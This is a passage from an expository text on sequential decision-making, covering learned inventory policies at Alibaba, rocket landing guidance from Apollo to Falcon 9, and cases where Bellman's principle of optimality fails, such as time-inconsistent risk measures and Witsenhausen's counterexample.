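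This makes sensible orders easier to find. It doesn't rule out any policy, because the network could learn to undo it. Alibaba trains the policy with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning. In tests on past data, DDPG without this structure raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10 percentage points and kept stock in the warehouse 6 days longer.

With the structure, DDPG also did better than direct adjustment, whereas the earlier studies would lead one to expect the opposite. Xie and colleagues found in artificial examples that direct adjustment fits the training data too closely when there are few demand histories. In one example with ten training histories, direct adjustment cost 26% more than the optimum, compared with 8% for DDPG. Alvo and colleagues had used more than 32,000 histories in their main tests, but Alibaba had 50,000, so a shortage of data may not explain the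 result there.

Alibaba measured the effect in operation three times:

| Period | Products | Compared with | Time in stock | Stockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | the other 90%, before and after | 9.5 days shorter | 0.83 percentage points lower |
| April 2025 | all imported and 87% of domestic products | a simulation of the old policies | 1 day shorter (imported), 2 days (domestic) | no clear difference |
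| July–August 2025 | imported products | the same months of 2024 | 20% shorter | not noticeably worse |

The first result is the largest but the least representative, because Alibaba chose products that were doing badly, some of which would probably have improved anyway. The second covers far more products, but its baseline was calculated rather than observed, although the calculation used Alibaba's actual delivery times. The third compares two real summers, so the policy's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed between them. None of the three was randomised, so Amazon's older trial has the stronger design. But the three results agree in direction, and by October 2025 the policy was managing every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, in more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

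### Is a few percent worth it?

The main objection to learned policies is that a well-tuned simple rule often comes within a few percent of the optimum with a tiny fraction of the effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that deep reinforcement learning matched strong rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than specialised ones. It also says the evidence before Alibaba's deployment came only from benchmarks, which overlooks Amazon's trial. Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Inventory Management*, still call the practical results mixed.

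An improvement of a few percent may be worthwhile only for a large retailer. Alibaba estimates that the April 2025 rollout reduced stock worth 5 billion yuan by 350 million, or 7%. The saving it calculates is only the cost of the capital tied up, which is 13.3 million yuan a year, or less than \$2 million. That may be enough for Alibaba, where one policy now covers every product. A firm with a hundredth of the stock would save about \$18,000 a year on the same terms, which wouldn't pay for one specialist.

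Another reply is that simple rules come so close only in textbook problems, where demand is steady and its distribution known. Real demand has seasons, promotions and jumps, and setting a good target level depends on forecasting them well. Alvo and colleagues found that neural policies consistently beat several forecast-based rules on sales records from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, although they had to invent the delivery times and shortage costs. The results from Amazon and Alibaba also support this reply, but both companies compared the learned policy with their existing system, which may not have been the best simple rule. Alibaba's policy is itself partly a simple rule, with a target level that a neural network sets.

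The case for learning should be strongest in networks, where good simple rules are scarcer, but the evidence there still comes from simulations. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) reports that a learned method for sharing limited capacity among products beat a replanning method in backtests. Amazon's trial tested a policy that orders each product separately, and Alibaba controls the stock of each warehouse separately. Neither deployment addresses how to divide a depot's stock among several shops, the problem that Clark and Scarf's method could not handle.

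## Landing a rocket: replanning and its margins

A rocket stage coming in to land also has to act, observe and act again. The state is its position, velocity and mass, plus any information the onboard computer has about the wind. The action is the strength and direction of the thrust, and the cost is propellant, with a very large extra cost for a crash. Position, velocity and mass take seven numbers, far too many for a table of costs-to-go. Landing computers therefore usually use *replanning*, also called model predictive control. The computer calculates a whole path to the ground from the present state, follows the first part of it, and then calculates a new path from the state the rocket has actually reached.

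The first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 has little room for error when it lands, because it has to reach zero speed at exactly zero height (Blackmore, 2017, *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*). If it brakes too late, it hits the ground while still moving. If it stops too high, it starts to climb again, and the only option left is to cut the engines and fall. Large engines are hard to throttle down far enough to hover, and hovering wastes propellant.

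### Braking from 100 m/s

Suppose a rocket is falling straight down at 100 m/s. Its engine gives an acceleration of 19.8 m/s², of which gravity cancels 9.8, so the rocket slows by 10 m/s every second. Ignoring air resistance and the loss of mass, it needs 100²/(2 × 10) = 500 m to stop. Starting the engine 500 m above the ground uses the least propellant, because the engine has to work against gravity for as long as it burns.

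If the thrust is 5% low, the rocket slows by only 9.01 m/s every second and needs 555 m to stop. If it starts braking at 500 m, it hits the ground at 31 m/s. Replanning can't help if the engine is already at full thrust.

If the plan uses only 90% of full thrust, a computer that notices the shortfall can open the throttle, but it has to do so before the rocket has fallen to 237 m, about 3 seconds after ignition. Below that height, even full thrust is too weak. Starting to brake at 555 m also gives a margin. If the engine is then at full strength, the rocket can throttle back to 95%, though this uses about 5% more propellant.

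### Apollo's polynomial path

Apollo's lunar module already replanned during its descent. Cherry (1964) set out the approach at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory in *A Class of Unified Explicit Methods For Steering Throttleable And Fixed-Thrust Rockets*. The plan might need to change on the way down because radar corrected the estimated velocity, an astronaut chose a different landing site, or the engine failed. Cherry therefore wanted the computer to recalculate the thrust from the measured state and the desired final state, rather than use steering rules with stored coefficients, which work only near the path for which engineers computed them.

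To make this easy, Cherry assumed a simple form for the path. In a one-dimensional version, let $y$ be the height, $v$ the vertical speed (negative when falling) and $T$ the time left. If the acceleration is $A + Bt$, the requirement of zero height and zero speed at time $T$ gives two linear equations, whose solution is

$$A = -\frac{4v}{T} - \frac{6y}{T^2}, \qquad B = -\frac{2(v + AT)}{T^2}.$$

For a rocket at 500 m falling at 100 m/s with 10 seconds left, this gives $A = 10$ and $B = 0$, which is the constant braking of the example above. If the engine produces 5% less thrust than planned, after 5 seconds the rocket is at 113 m and falling at 55 m/s. The formula then gives an acceleration of 16.9 m/s², which takes 35% more thrust than the original plan.

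The formula does not include the engine's limits, so engineers had to choose manoeuvres that stayed within them. It also becomes too sensitive to errors as the landing nears its end. A 1 m height error changes the commanded acceleration by 0.06 m/s² with 10 seconds left and by 6 m/s² with 1 second left. Cherry therefore stopped recomputing the coefficients in the last few seconds.

In Cherry's simulations, steering the spacecraft into a given plane took negligibly more propellant than the true optimum. Allan Klumpp, at the same laboratory, later developed the version that flew, which used a higher-order polynomial that also set the acceleration at the target. In 1967 Stern described work by Charles Price on a crewed lunar landing that considered, besides propellant, how smooth the path was and how long the astronaut could see the landing site.

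### Making the problem convex

The path that uses the least propellant while respecting every limit is harder to compute. In *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing*, Acikmese and Ploen (2007) recast the problem as a convex one. A convex problem has no false optimum where a solver could get stuck, and a computer can solve it to a given accuracy in a limited number of steps.

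Let $r$ be the position, $v$ the velocity, $m$ the mass, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $F$ the thrust, a vector whose length is $\|F\|$. Then

$$\dot r = v, \qquad \dot v = \frac{F}{m} + g, \qquad \dot m = -\alpha \|F\|, \qquad F_{\min} \le \|F\| \le F_{\max},$$

where the dots mark rates of change and $\alpha$ is the propellant used per unit of thrust. The trouble comes from $F_{\min}$. As Carson, Açıkmeşe and Blackmore explain in *Lossless Convexification of Powered-Descent Guidance with Non-Convex Thrust Bound and Pointing Constraints*, the thrusters can't be shut off once they are lit. The permitted thrusts therefore form a ball with a hole in the middle. Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both permitted, but their average, zero, is not.

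The solution is to add a *slack variable* $\sigma$, which stands for the rate at which the engine burns propellant, and to require only that

$$\|F\| \le \sigma, \qquad F_{\min} \le \sigma \le F_{\max}, \qquad \dot m = -\alpha\sigma.$$

This fills the hole, but it also allows solutions in which the engine burns propellant at the rate $\sigma$ and produces less than $\sigma$ of thrust, which no real engine can do. The relaxed problem is useful only if thrust never falls below $\sigma$ in its best solution.

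Let $p$ be a vector that gives the propellant saved later by a small change of velocity in each direction. It is the slope of the cost-to-go with its sign reversed, like the value of stored water in a reservoir. For a given burn rate, the most valuable thrust points along $p$ and is as strong as possible, so $\|F\| = \sigma$ unless $p$ is zero, in which case thrust has no value in any direction.

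With constant gravity and no air resistance, $p$ changes at a constant rate as long as the path doesn't reach a position limit. An extra metre per second with ten seconds left also shifts the final position by ten metres, so the value of extra velocity depends linearly on the time left. The conditions for an optimal landing rule out $p$ being zero throughout, so with a constant rate of change it passes through zero at most once. The best relaxed solution therefore respects the minimum thrust at every moment except possibly one, and it is also the best solution of the original problem. Engineers call this *lossless convexification*.

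The equations are still nonlinear because they divide thrust by mass. Replacing thrust with thrust per unit of mass, and mass with its logarithm, removes this nonlinearity, but the limits on thrust then need a small approximation.

The plan that uses the least propellant runs the engine at maximum, then minimum, then maximum thrust, with nothing in between. Lu and Davami (2024), in *Rethinking Propellant-Optimal Powered Descent Guidance*, point out that such sudden switches are hard on an engine. The plan also leaves no extra thrust for corrections whenever it calls for maximum thrust.

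Sometimes no path reaches the target. Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf extended the method to find the path that lands closest to the target in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization*.

### Tests and flights

Jackson and Pavone (2017), in *Extreme Engineering*, name Blackmore as a co-inventor of G-FOLD, a landing algorithm based on this work. In 2013 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Masten Space Systems tested it on a small rocket in the Mojave Desert. The rocket calculated a new path in flight and landed on a pad about half a mile away.

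Earth's atmosphere is about 100 times as dense as that of Mars, so a planner for landing on Earth can't neglect its forces. Blackmore describes a Falcon 9 flight as a series of chances to correct errors. Winds push the rocket off course on the way up, and the burn that sends it back towards the launch site reduces the error. Winds increase the error again during re-entry, when the rocket steers with fins, and the landing burn is the last chance to move sideways. At touchdown, at least 99% of the possible variations have to fall within the landing zone, which requires an accuracy of 10 m for a ship and 30 m for the pad at Cape Canaveral.

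The onboard computer has a fraction of a second to find a path for the landing burn. The rocket will crash if the computer finds no path, and may run out of propellant if the path is wasteful. SpaceX solves the problem with code from CVXGEN, a program that generates a fast solver for one particular type of convex problem. Blackmore doesn't disclose the cost function, how often the computer replans, or how much thrust and propellant it holds in reserve.

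Speed remained an obstacle for longer on other missions. Sprague (2024) reports in *Onboard decision-making record* that a team from the University of Washington and NASA's Johnson Space Center had cut the calculation time to less than one second, as NASA required. Some designers still avoid solving an optimisation problem on board. The preliminary design for Argonaut, a European lunar lander, uses simpler steering rules derived from an optimal path, partly because they are easier to verify.

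### What replanning leaves out

The Bellman policy minimises the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go, but replanning has no table or formula for the cost-to-go. In its usual form, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(s_k,u_k) \quad \text{with} \quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k,u_k,\bar w),$$

where $s_0$ is the present state, $f$ gives the next state and $\bar w$ is the expected disturbance. The rocket carries out $u_0$ and the computer solves the problem again. If nothing is random, this gives the same actions as the Bellman policy. It also does so in the linear-quadratic problem, where the best action is the same with noise as without. In general, though, each plan is a fixed list of actions, calculated as if nothing unexpected could happen and nobody would learn anything on the way down.

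Suppose the engine in the braking example has a 10% chance of being 5% weak, and nobody can tell before ignition. A computer that plans with the average thrust starts braking at 505 m, and the rocket crashes one time in ten. Under the Bellman policy, with a high enough penalty for a crash, the computer starts braking at 555 m, measures the thrust, and throttles back if the engine is at full strength. No fixed schedule of throttle settings could land the rocket in both cases.

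Replanning also does not account for the value of keeping options open. For example, a lander might be midway between two possible sites, each 100 m away. Only one is free of rocks, and there is a 60% chance that it is the left one. A camera will show which one is clear when the lander is lower. Moving sideways takes 1 kg of propellant per 10 m now and 3 kg per 10 m later. If the computer plans for the likelier case, the lander moves left immediately, using 10 kg, and has a 40% chance of needing another 60 kg to cross to the other site. That is 34 kg on average and 70 kg at worst. Staying in the middle until the camera shows which site is clear takes 30 kg in either case.

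A fixed plan designed to work under the worst disturbances tends to be too cautious, as Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Optimal Control for Autonomous Precision Landing via Set-based Dynamic Programming*. If each of 20 steps can push a lander 1 m off course, a fixed plan has to allow for an error of 20 m, while a policy that corrects each error before the next one only has to allow for 1 m at a time.

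### How much throttle to hold back

A less cautious approach is to work out how large the later corrections will probably be and reserve just enough thrust for them. Ridderhof and Tsiotras, in *Minimum-fuel Powered Descent in the Presence of Random Disturbances*, use the rule

$$F = \bar F + K(x - \bar x),$$

where $\bar F$ is the planned thrust, $x$ is the actual position and velocity, $\bar x$ is the planned one, and $K$ is a gain from a Riccati equation, as in linear-quadratic control. The corrections are random, but the method gives their covariance at every moment before the descent begins. The planner then narrows the range for $\bar F$ so that the total thrust stays within the engine's limits with a chosen probability.

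For example, suppose an engine can run between 30% and 80% of full thrust, and the corrections have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. To keep the chance of crossing each limit to at most one in a thousand, the plan should stay between about 36% and 74%. The planned range can be wider when corrections are likely to be smaller.

Ridderhof and Tsiotras simulated a descent stage like the one that carried the Curiosity rover. The simulated stage weighs 1,905 kg, including 400 kg of propellant, and is 1,500 m above Mars when the landing point moves to 2,000 m behind it. They ran 2,000 trials for each way of setting the margin. The last column shows how far the variance of the final state exceeds its target in the worst direction. The target is 10 m² for each position coordinate.

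| Margin on thrust | Mean propellant | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 kg | 31 |
| Small and constant, tuned by trial and error | 368 kg | 18 |
| Large and constant | 400 kg | 14 |
| Calculated, within limits 95% of the time | 367 kg | 0.6 |
| Calculated, within limits 99.9% of the time | 380 kg | 0.002 |

The large constant margin uses nearly all the propellant on board. The paper describes it as meeting the accuracy target, although the tabulated errors exceed that target. The calculated margin at 95% needs no more propellant than the tuned one and is far more accurate. Going from 95% to 99.9% uses another 13 kg of propellant and improves accuracy only slightly. These comparisons hold for disturbances that behave as the model assumes.

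This method comes closer to the Bellman policy than ordinary replanning does, because the plan allows for later corrections. But the corrections have to be proportional to the deviation, and the planner minimises only the propellant used by $\bar F$.

### A limit on the risk of failure

Space agencies often express safety as a minimum probability of success. Operators decided whether to correct the rovers' course before entry by checking that the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (2014), Ono, Pavone and colleagues built such a limit into the backward calculation.

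The obstacle is that the probability of failing at least once is not a sum of costs over stages. The probability of any failure is, however, at most the sum of the probabilities of failure at each stage. Ono and colleagues limit this sum instead, which is slightly stricter than necessary. They then charge a price $\lambda$ for each failure and minimise

$$E\Big[\text{cost} + \lambda \sum_{k} I_k\Big],$$

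where $I_k$ is 1 if the state at stage $k$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a given price, this is an ordinary dynamic programming problem. A second backward calculation gives the risk of the resulting policy. If the risk is above the limit $\Delta$, the program raises the price, and otherwise it lowers it, until it has found almost the lowest price that keeps the risk within the limit.

The test case for the method is a Mars landing with three corrections. The first can shift the predicted landing point by up to 3,000 m and adds a random error that stays within about 500 m. The second can shift it by up to 20 m, with an error within about 10 m, and the third by up to 6 m, with an error within about 2 m. The state is the predicted landing point on a map of real Martian terrain, 2 km on each side with a resolution of 1 m, which gives four million states at each stage. Landing on a rock or a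 steep slope counts as a failure. The cost is the distance the rover then has to drive to visit a specified number of scientific targets.

| Limit on risk | Price of a failure | Calculated risk | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.99% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

A planner who had to guess the penalty for failure would probably get it wrong, because raising the penalty by about a quarter reduces the risk a hundredfold. Setting a limit on the risk can also lead to a poor choice. With a 1% limit, the policy accepts a risk of almost 1% to save less than 8 m of driving, which nobody would knowingly choose. It is better to compute policies for several limits and compare them, as in the table.

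In the middle row, the policy uses only a sixth of the permitted risk because the best aiming point jumps from one scientific target to another when the penalty on risk reaches a certain value. Below that value the risk is too high, and above it the risk is much lower than necessary.

In 40 further runs with randomly placed targets and a limit of 0.1%, the calculation took about three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time. It can run before the flight, so the spacecraft only has to look up its corrections. A separate path-planning test compared limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the actual failure rates in 10,000 simulations were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. The landing model is small because it leaves out velocity, mass and thrust, and it assumes that the spacecraft knows its predicted landing point exactly. The model covers where to aim but not how to control the engine.

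### Learned policies and sets of safe states

Controlling the engine with a policy computed in advance requires a substitute for the seven-dimensional table. In *Deep L1 Stochastic Optimal Control Policies for Planetary Soft Landing*, Pereira, Duarte and colleagues train a neural network on simulated descents with random disturbances. Their method needs no grid because it uses a link between the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and averages over random paths. Training penalizes thrust in proportion to its size instead of its square, because a quadratic penalty can raise propellant use by as much as 50% in some examples. The policy respects limits on thrust, but training only penalizes violations of the position and speed limits, so the lander is not guaranteed to stay within them.

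Kamath and colleagues keep such limits exact by storing sets of states instead of costs. A *controllable set* contains every state from which the lander can still reach its target in a given number of steps. In the braking example with one step size left out, it would contain every combination of height and speed from which the rocket can still stop in time. The calculation starts with the target and works backwards, each time finding the states from which some permitted thrust leads into the set it has just found.

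The researchers add the propellant still needed as one more coordinate. A point belongs to the set if the lander can reach the target from that state with that much propellant, so the lowest such amount is the cost-to-go. This is dynamic programming without listing states one by one. The sets are convex shapes with flat sides, and the researchers describe them in a way that keeps the computation manageable in eight dimensions. At each step in flight, the computer solves a small problem to find the thrust that leads into the next set with the least propellant.

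The researchers shrink each set before stepping back from it, so that no disturbance below a certain size can push the lander out. They simulated 100 lunar descents from a height of 4,000 m in steps of 15 seconds, with navigation errors that started at up to about 30 m and decreased on the way down. They required a success probability of 95%, and all 100 runs succeeded, which they attribute to several cautious approximations in the method.

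The simulations counted a landing as successful before touchdown, if the lander could reach the target in a final 15 seconds without further disturbances. The landers finished roughly 155 m above the ground, descending at about 16 m/s, in states that met this condition. In the braking example, the harm from a weak engine occurs during that last stretch. The researchers still had to write fast code and find out whether the method's memory needs and computing time suit an onboard computer.

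## When the principle of optimality fails

The backward calculation assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs at each step, that the state contains everything relevant to the future, and that each minimum exists. It also assumes that the decision maker wants the lowest expected total cost, knows the probabilities, and never loses information. If one of these assumptions is false, the later part of the best plan may no longer be best when the time comes. Most of these failures can be repaired, usually by enlarging the state.

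### Costs that don't add up

Suppose the first leg of a journey costs 3 and the second costs 0 or 1, depending on the route. The traveller pays the remainder after dividing the total by 4. That is 3 with the cheaper second leg but 0 with the more expensive one, because the total is then 4. The best journey therefore uses the more expensive second leg, and a calculation that keeps only the lowest cost from the halfway point onwards will miss it.

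The principle holds again if the state includes the running total. In the state "halfway, having paid 3", the more expensive leg is the best choice. But each place on the map then becomes up to four states. If the fare depended in some irregular way on an ordinary total between 0 and 999, each place could become 1,000 states.

Iwamoto (1977), in *The Second Principle of Optimality*, names two properties that earlier work had assumed, sometimes implicitly. Recursiveness means the total can be calculated from the first cost and the total for the remaining steps. Monotonicity means improving the total for the remaining steps never makes the overall total worse. If the total is defined as the remainder when the sum of the costs is divided by a fixed number, it is recursive but not monotone.

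A smaller fix sometimes works. Suppose returns are multiplied instead of added, and some are negative. After a first factor of −2, the lowest remaining product gives the highest overall product. If the problem is deterministic, we can store the highest and lowest products obtainable from each state instead of tracking the running product.

### The dispute over Bellman's wording

Whether the journey is a counterexample to Bellman's principle depends on what counts as a state. In his address, Bellman measured success by the final state alone. The final state must then include the amount paid, so the running total must be part of the state from the start. Powell's definition, which requires a state to contain everything needed to compute costs, leads to the same conclusion. Moshe Sniedovich has defended Bellman's original wording and emphasises this condition on the final state.

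Others spelled out the assumptions behind the principle. Karlin re-examined it for problems without chance in 1955, and Eric Denardo and L. G. Mitten built a general theory on monotonicity in 1967. Taken literally, the principle can fail even for a monotone problem. Suppose a journey is rated by its most expensive leg, the first leg costs 5, and the second costs either 0 or 4. Both journeys rate 5, so both are optimal, even though one includes the more expensive second leg. The backward calculation still finds an optimal journey, but Bellman's claim that the remaining decisions must be optimal is too strong.

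The principle can also fail when outcomes are random. An optimal policy can contain mistakes in states that it never reaches, and Porteus describes a subtler case in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* (1975), where the state can occur but has probability zero. For example, if the next state is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, a policy can choose a bad action when the number is exactly 1/2 without raising its expected cost. Redefining optimality restores the principle, but the new definition is weaker. Porteus recommends relying on the optimality equations instead.

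### Plans that tomorrow's decision maker rejects

A more serious problem arises when the goal is not an expected total. Suppose a player tosses a coin. On tails, the player loses 10 and the game ends. On heads, the player can stop or play a second round, losing 8 or 12 with equal probability.

A player who wants the smallest possible variance should plan to play the second round. That plan keeps the total loss close to 10, with a variance of 2, compared with 25 for a plan to stop. But a player who has survived the toss and still wants the smallest variance will stop, because stopping has no variance and the second round has a variance of 4. The variance of the total has two parts, the average variance that remains after the toss and the variance between the average losses that follow heads and tails. After the toss, only the first part is left to minimise. The same reversal happens if the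 player minimises the average loss plus half the variance. Before the toss, the plan to play on scores 11 and the plan to stop scores 17.5, but after the player survives the toss, stopping scores 0 and playing on scores 12.

Quantiles have the same defect. Suppose a firm wants to minimise the 90th percentile of its cost. There is an 80% chance that nothing goes wrong. If something does, the firm can pay 5 for a repair that is sure to work, or try a second repair that is equally likely to work or fail, and costs nothing if it works and 20 if it fails.

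| | Certain repair | Cheap repair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% cost level, before anything happens | 5 | 0 |
| 90% cost level, after something has gone wrong | 5 | 20 |

Before a breakdown, the firm prefers the cheap repair because its 10% chance of failure is just small enough to ignore. After the breakdown, that chance is 50%, so the firm changes its mind.

There are four main ways to deal with such conflicts:

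- **Commitment.** The firm signs a contract for the cheap repair in advance. This gives the best result by today's standard, but the firm must be able to bind itself, and it will regret the contract if something breaks.
- **Consistent planning.** The economist Robert Strotz proposed in the mid-1950s that people should choose the best plan they will actually follow. The firm predicts that it will choose the certain repair and accepts a 90% level of 5. The calculation still runs backwards, but as a game against one's later selves, and the result can be worse by today's standard than commitment.
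- **Enlarged states.** The firm fixes a limit, such as 0, and minimises the chance that its total cost exceeds it, with the running total as part of the state. This is an expected cost, so the recursion works. Repeating the calculation for other limits finds the best quantile. For variance, the player minimises the expected squared distance from a fixed number $m$ and then searches for the best $m$, which is 10 in the game. The price is an extra state variable, a search, and a later self who has to keep pursuing the original limit or $m$.
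- **Nested risk measures.** The firm applies its measure of risk again at every stage, to the immediate cost plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. This gives a Bellman equation and consistent choices, but it changes the goal.

The change of goal can be large. Suppose each month has a 10% chance of being dry, independently of the others, and a dry month costs 10. Over two months, the average cost in the worst 10% of cases is 11. The nested version takes the worst 10% in each month and gives 20, the cost of two dry months, which has only a 1% chance of occurring. Over a year it gives 120, the cost of twelve dry months. The weighting of bad scenarios in Brazil's reservoir model raises the same issue. Applying the weighting once to the total cost of several years can produce plans that later decision makers reject. Applying it at each stage is consistent, but the stated percentages then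 no longer describe the worst cases for the whole period.

The principle of optimality holds without modification for some objectives that aren't plain sums. For example, it holds for the exponential objective in the gold-mine problem, because the gold already extracted multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and so doesn't change which option is best.

Discounting can cause the same conflict even when nothing is random. Suppose a person gives a reward full weight today, half weight after one day and a third after two. Today, 17 in two days is worth 5.67 and 10 tomorrow is worth 5, so the person plans to wait for the 17. Tomorrow, the 10 will be worth 10 and the 17 only 8.5, so the person will take the 10. Now suppose the person could also take 5.4 today. A person who expects to stick to the plan will turn it down and end up with the 10, which is worth only 5 today. Strotz's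 consistent planner predicts the change of plan and takes the 5.4.

A constant discount factor avoids the reversal because each day's delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. The factor can also vary between calendar dates without causing a reversal. A reversal can occur when the factor depends on how far away the reward is, with the distance measured anew from each current day.

### Two controllers who know different things

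In the linear-quadratic problem, one controller remembers every measurement and action. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much depends on this. In his problem, the initial state $x_0$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and two controllers act in turn:

1. The first sees $x_0$ exactly and chooses $u_1$, which moves the state to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$.
2. The second sees only $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is an independent normal error with variance 1, and chooses $u_2$, which leaves a final state of $x_1 - u_2$.

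They share the goal of minimising

$$E\big[k^2 u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\big].$$

The first controller has perfect information but incurs a cost for acting, while the second incurs none but has poor information. If the second also knew $x_0$ and the first controller's rule, the total cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could cancel the state exactly.

The standard example has $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$. If the first controller does nothing, the second must estimate the state from the noisy measurement, and the cost is 0.9615. If the first removes the whole state, the cost is 1. Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the lowest cost for linear rules is 0.96, which two rules achieve. The first controller removes 4.2% of the state under one rule and 95.8% under the other. Zhu and Başar also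 point out that these values of $k$ and $\sigma$ are particularly unfavourable for linear rules.

A simple nonlinear rule does far better. The first controller moves every positive state to 4 and every negative one to −4. If $x_0$ is 6, the move costs 0.04 × 2² = 0.16. The second controller might then measure 4.7, but since the state can only be 4 or −4, it chooses 4 and leaves no error. It picks the wrong sign only if the measurement error exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. The expected cost is about 0.365, nearly all of it for the first controller's moves.

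In *signalling*, the first controller uses its action both to change the state and to make it easy for the second controller to estimate. Signalling has no value in the ordinary linear-quadratic problem because the controller already knows its own past actions and measurements.

Using more than two levels reduces the cost further, because the first controller doesn't have to move the state as far. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gets its best result with seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8.

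| First controller's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole state | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's own two-level rule | 0.4043 |
| Best two-level rule | about 0.3648 |
| Seven flat levels | 0.1712 |
| Best numerical rules | about 0.1669 |

In *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), Kron, Gattami and colleagues reached a cost of 0.166925, then the lowest known. In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019), Tseng reached 0.166897 and described it as very close to the best known result, which came from a 2017 algorithm by Tseng and Tang. The numerical work of 2025 and 2026 has not clearly improved on this. The 2025 paper also gives a cost of 0.16 for a different set of levels, but those levels don't satisfy the paper's own optimality equations.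 Slightly sloping steps give a lower cost than flat ones, and Ajorlou and Jadbabaie proved that a class of such rules is locally optimal in *Slopey Quantizers Are Locally Optimal for Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2016).

For decades nobody knew exactly when linear rules are optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, solved this problem. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, a linear rule is optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, it is optimal only if $k$ is at least

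$$k_c = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad \text{where } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1 \text{ and } 0 < q < 1.$$

With $\sigma = 5$ the boundary is about 1.98, so the standard example is far inside the nonlinear region. At this $\sigma$, signalling remains worthwhile until squared effort is weighted nearly four times as heavily as squared error.

Lu and Li also proved that below the boundary no ordinary formula, such as one built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, can describe an optimal rule for the first controller. Under an optimal rule, the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_0$ never settles down as $x_0$ grows, whereas it would under any such formula. The proof does not rule out a simple rule with almost the same cost. Near the boundary, the gain from nonlinearity may be tiny. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 pairs of $k$ and $\sigma$ below the boundary and found a rule better than the best linear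 one at only 39.

The backward calculation fails here because the second controller's belief about $x_1$ depends on the first controller's entire rule. After measuring 4.7, the second controller should choose 4 if the first uses the two-level rule, and about 4.5 if the first does nothing. The calculation therefore cannot assign a value to a measurement until the first controller's rule is fixed.

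Witsenhausen later showed how to restore the recursion by imagining a planner who chooses rules in advance, each mapping a controller's observations to its actions. The planner's state is the probability distribution of all the relevant variables. This method is valid, but its state space is enormous, since even a problem with one number per controller now has a distribution as its state.

Restricting the controllers' rules makes the problem manageable. Zhu and Başar study a chain of controllers in which all but the last must use linear rules. The distribution then stays normal, and its variance is the only state variable. With three controllers and the standard numbers, the best rules they found reduce the objective to 0.901, compared with 0.9615 if only the last controller acts. If the initial variance rises from 25 to just over 28, the best linear plan changes abruptly from one in which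 the first two controllers share the work to one in which they do almost nothing.

### Learning unknown probabilities

The Bellman equation requires the probabilities of what happens next, and when these are estimated, errors can make a poor policy look good. One solution is to treat the unknown quantities as part of the state. Powell regards beliefs as an ordinary part of the state, alongside things the decision maker can measure directly.

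Suppose a quantity $x$ starts at 4 and changes to $x + bu$ after an action $u$. Nobody knows whether $b$ is 1 or −1, and both are equally likely. There are two actions, each free, and after each one the controller pays $x^2$. If $\pi$ is the probability that $b = 1$, the Bellman equation is

$$J_k(x,\pi) = \min_u E\big[(x')^2 + J_{k+1}(x',\pi')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the next value and $\pi'$ the updated probability.

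A controller that replaces $b$ with its average, zero, calculates that acting has no effect, so it does nothing and incurs a cost of 16 twice. A controller that accounts for the uncertainty but looks only one step ahead also does nothing, because any nonzero action $u$ raises the expected next cost to $16 + u^2$. But an action of 0.1 reveals the sign of $b$ while raising the first expected cost only to 16.01. The controller can then bring $x$ to exactly zero, so the total expected cost falls from 32 to 16.01.

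The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this *dual control* around 1960, because each action both steers the system and serves as an experiment. If steering were the only purpose, the best action here would be to do nothing. The example also violates the assumption that each minimum exists. A smaller test is always better as long as it isn't zero, so there is no best size, and the controller has to settle for a result close to 16. With noisy measurements, a very small test would reveal almost nothing, and the best size would depend on the noise.

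Dual control problems without special structure can rarely be solved exactly, because every unknown quantity adds at least one dimension to the belief state. In practice, decision makers often use a simpler policy and add some deliberate experiments.

### Planning for the worst model

The alternative is to plan for the worst probabilities that seem possible. If $P(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, the equation becomes

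$$J_k(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in P(s,a)} \Big[\, c_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s')\, J_{k+1}(s') \Big].$$

This is like Bellman's equation for games, with nature as the opponent. It gives the best worst-case policy if the set of models is *rectangular*, meaning that nature's choice of probabilities for one state, action and stage doesn't restrict its choices for any other.

For example, a company will send a trader to sell either ice cream or umbrellas, with equal probability. The ice cream seller loses 10 if it rains, and the umbrella seller loses 10 if it doesn't. The chance of rain is either 20% or 80%, and nobody knows which. After learning the assignment, the trader can buy full insurance for 6.

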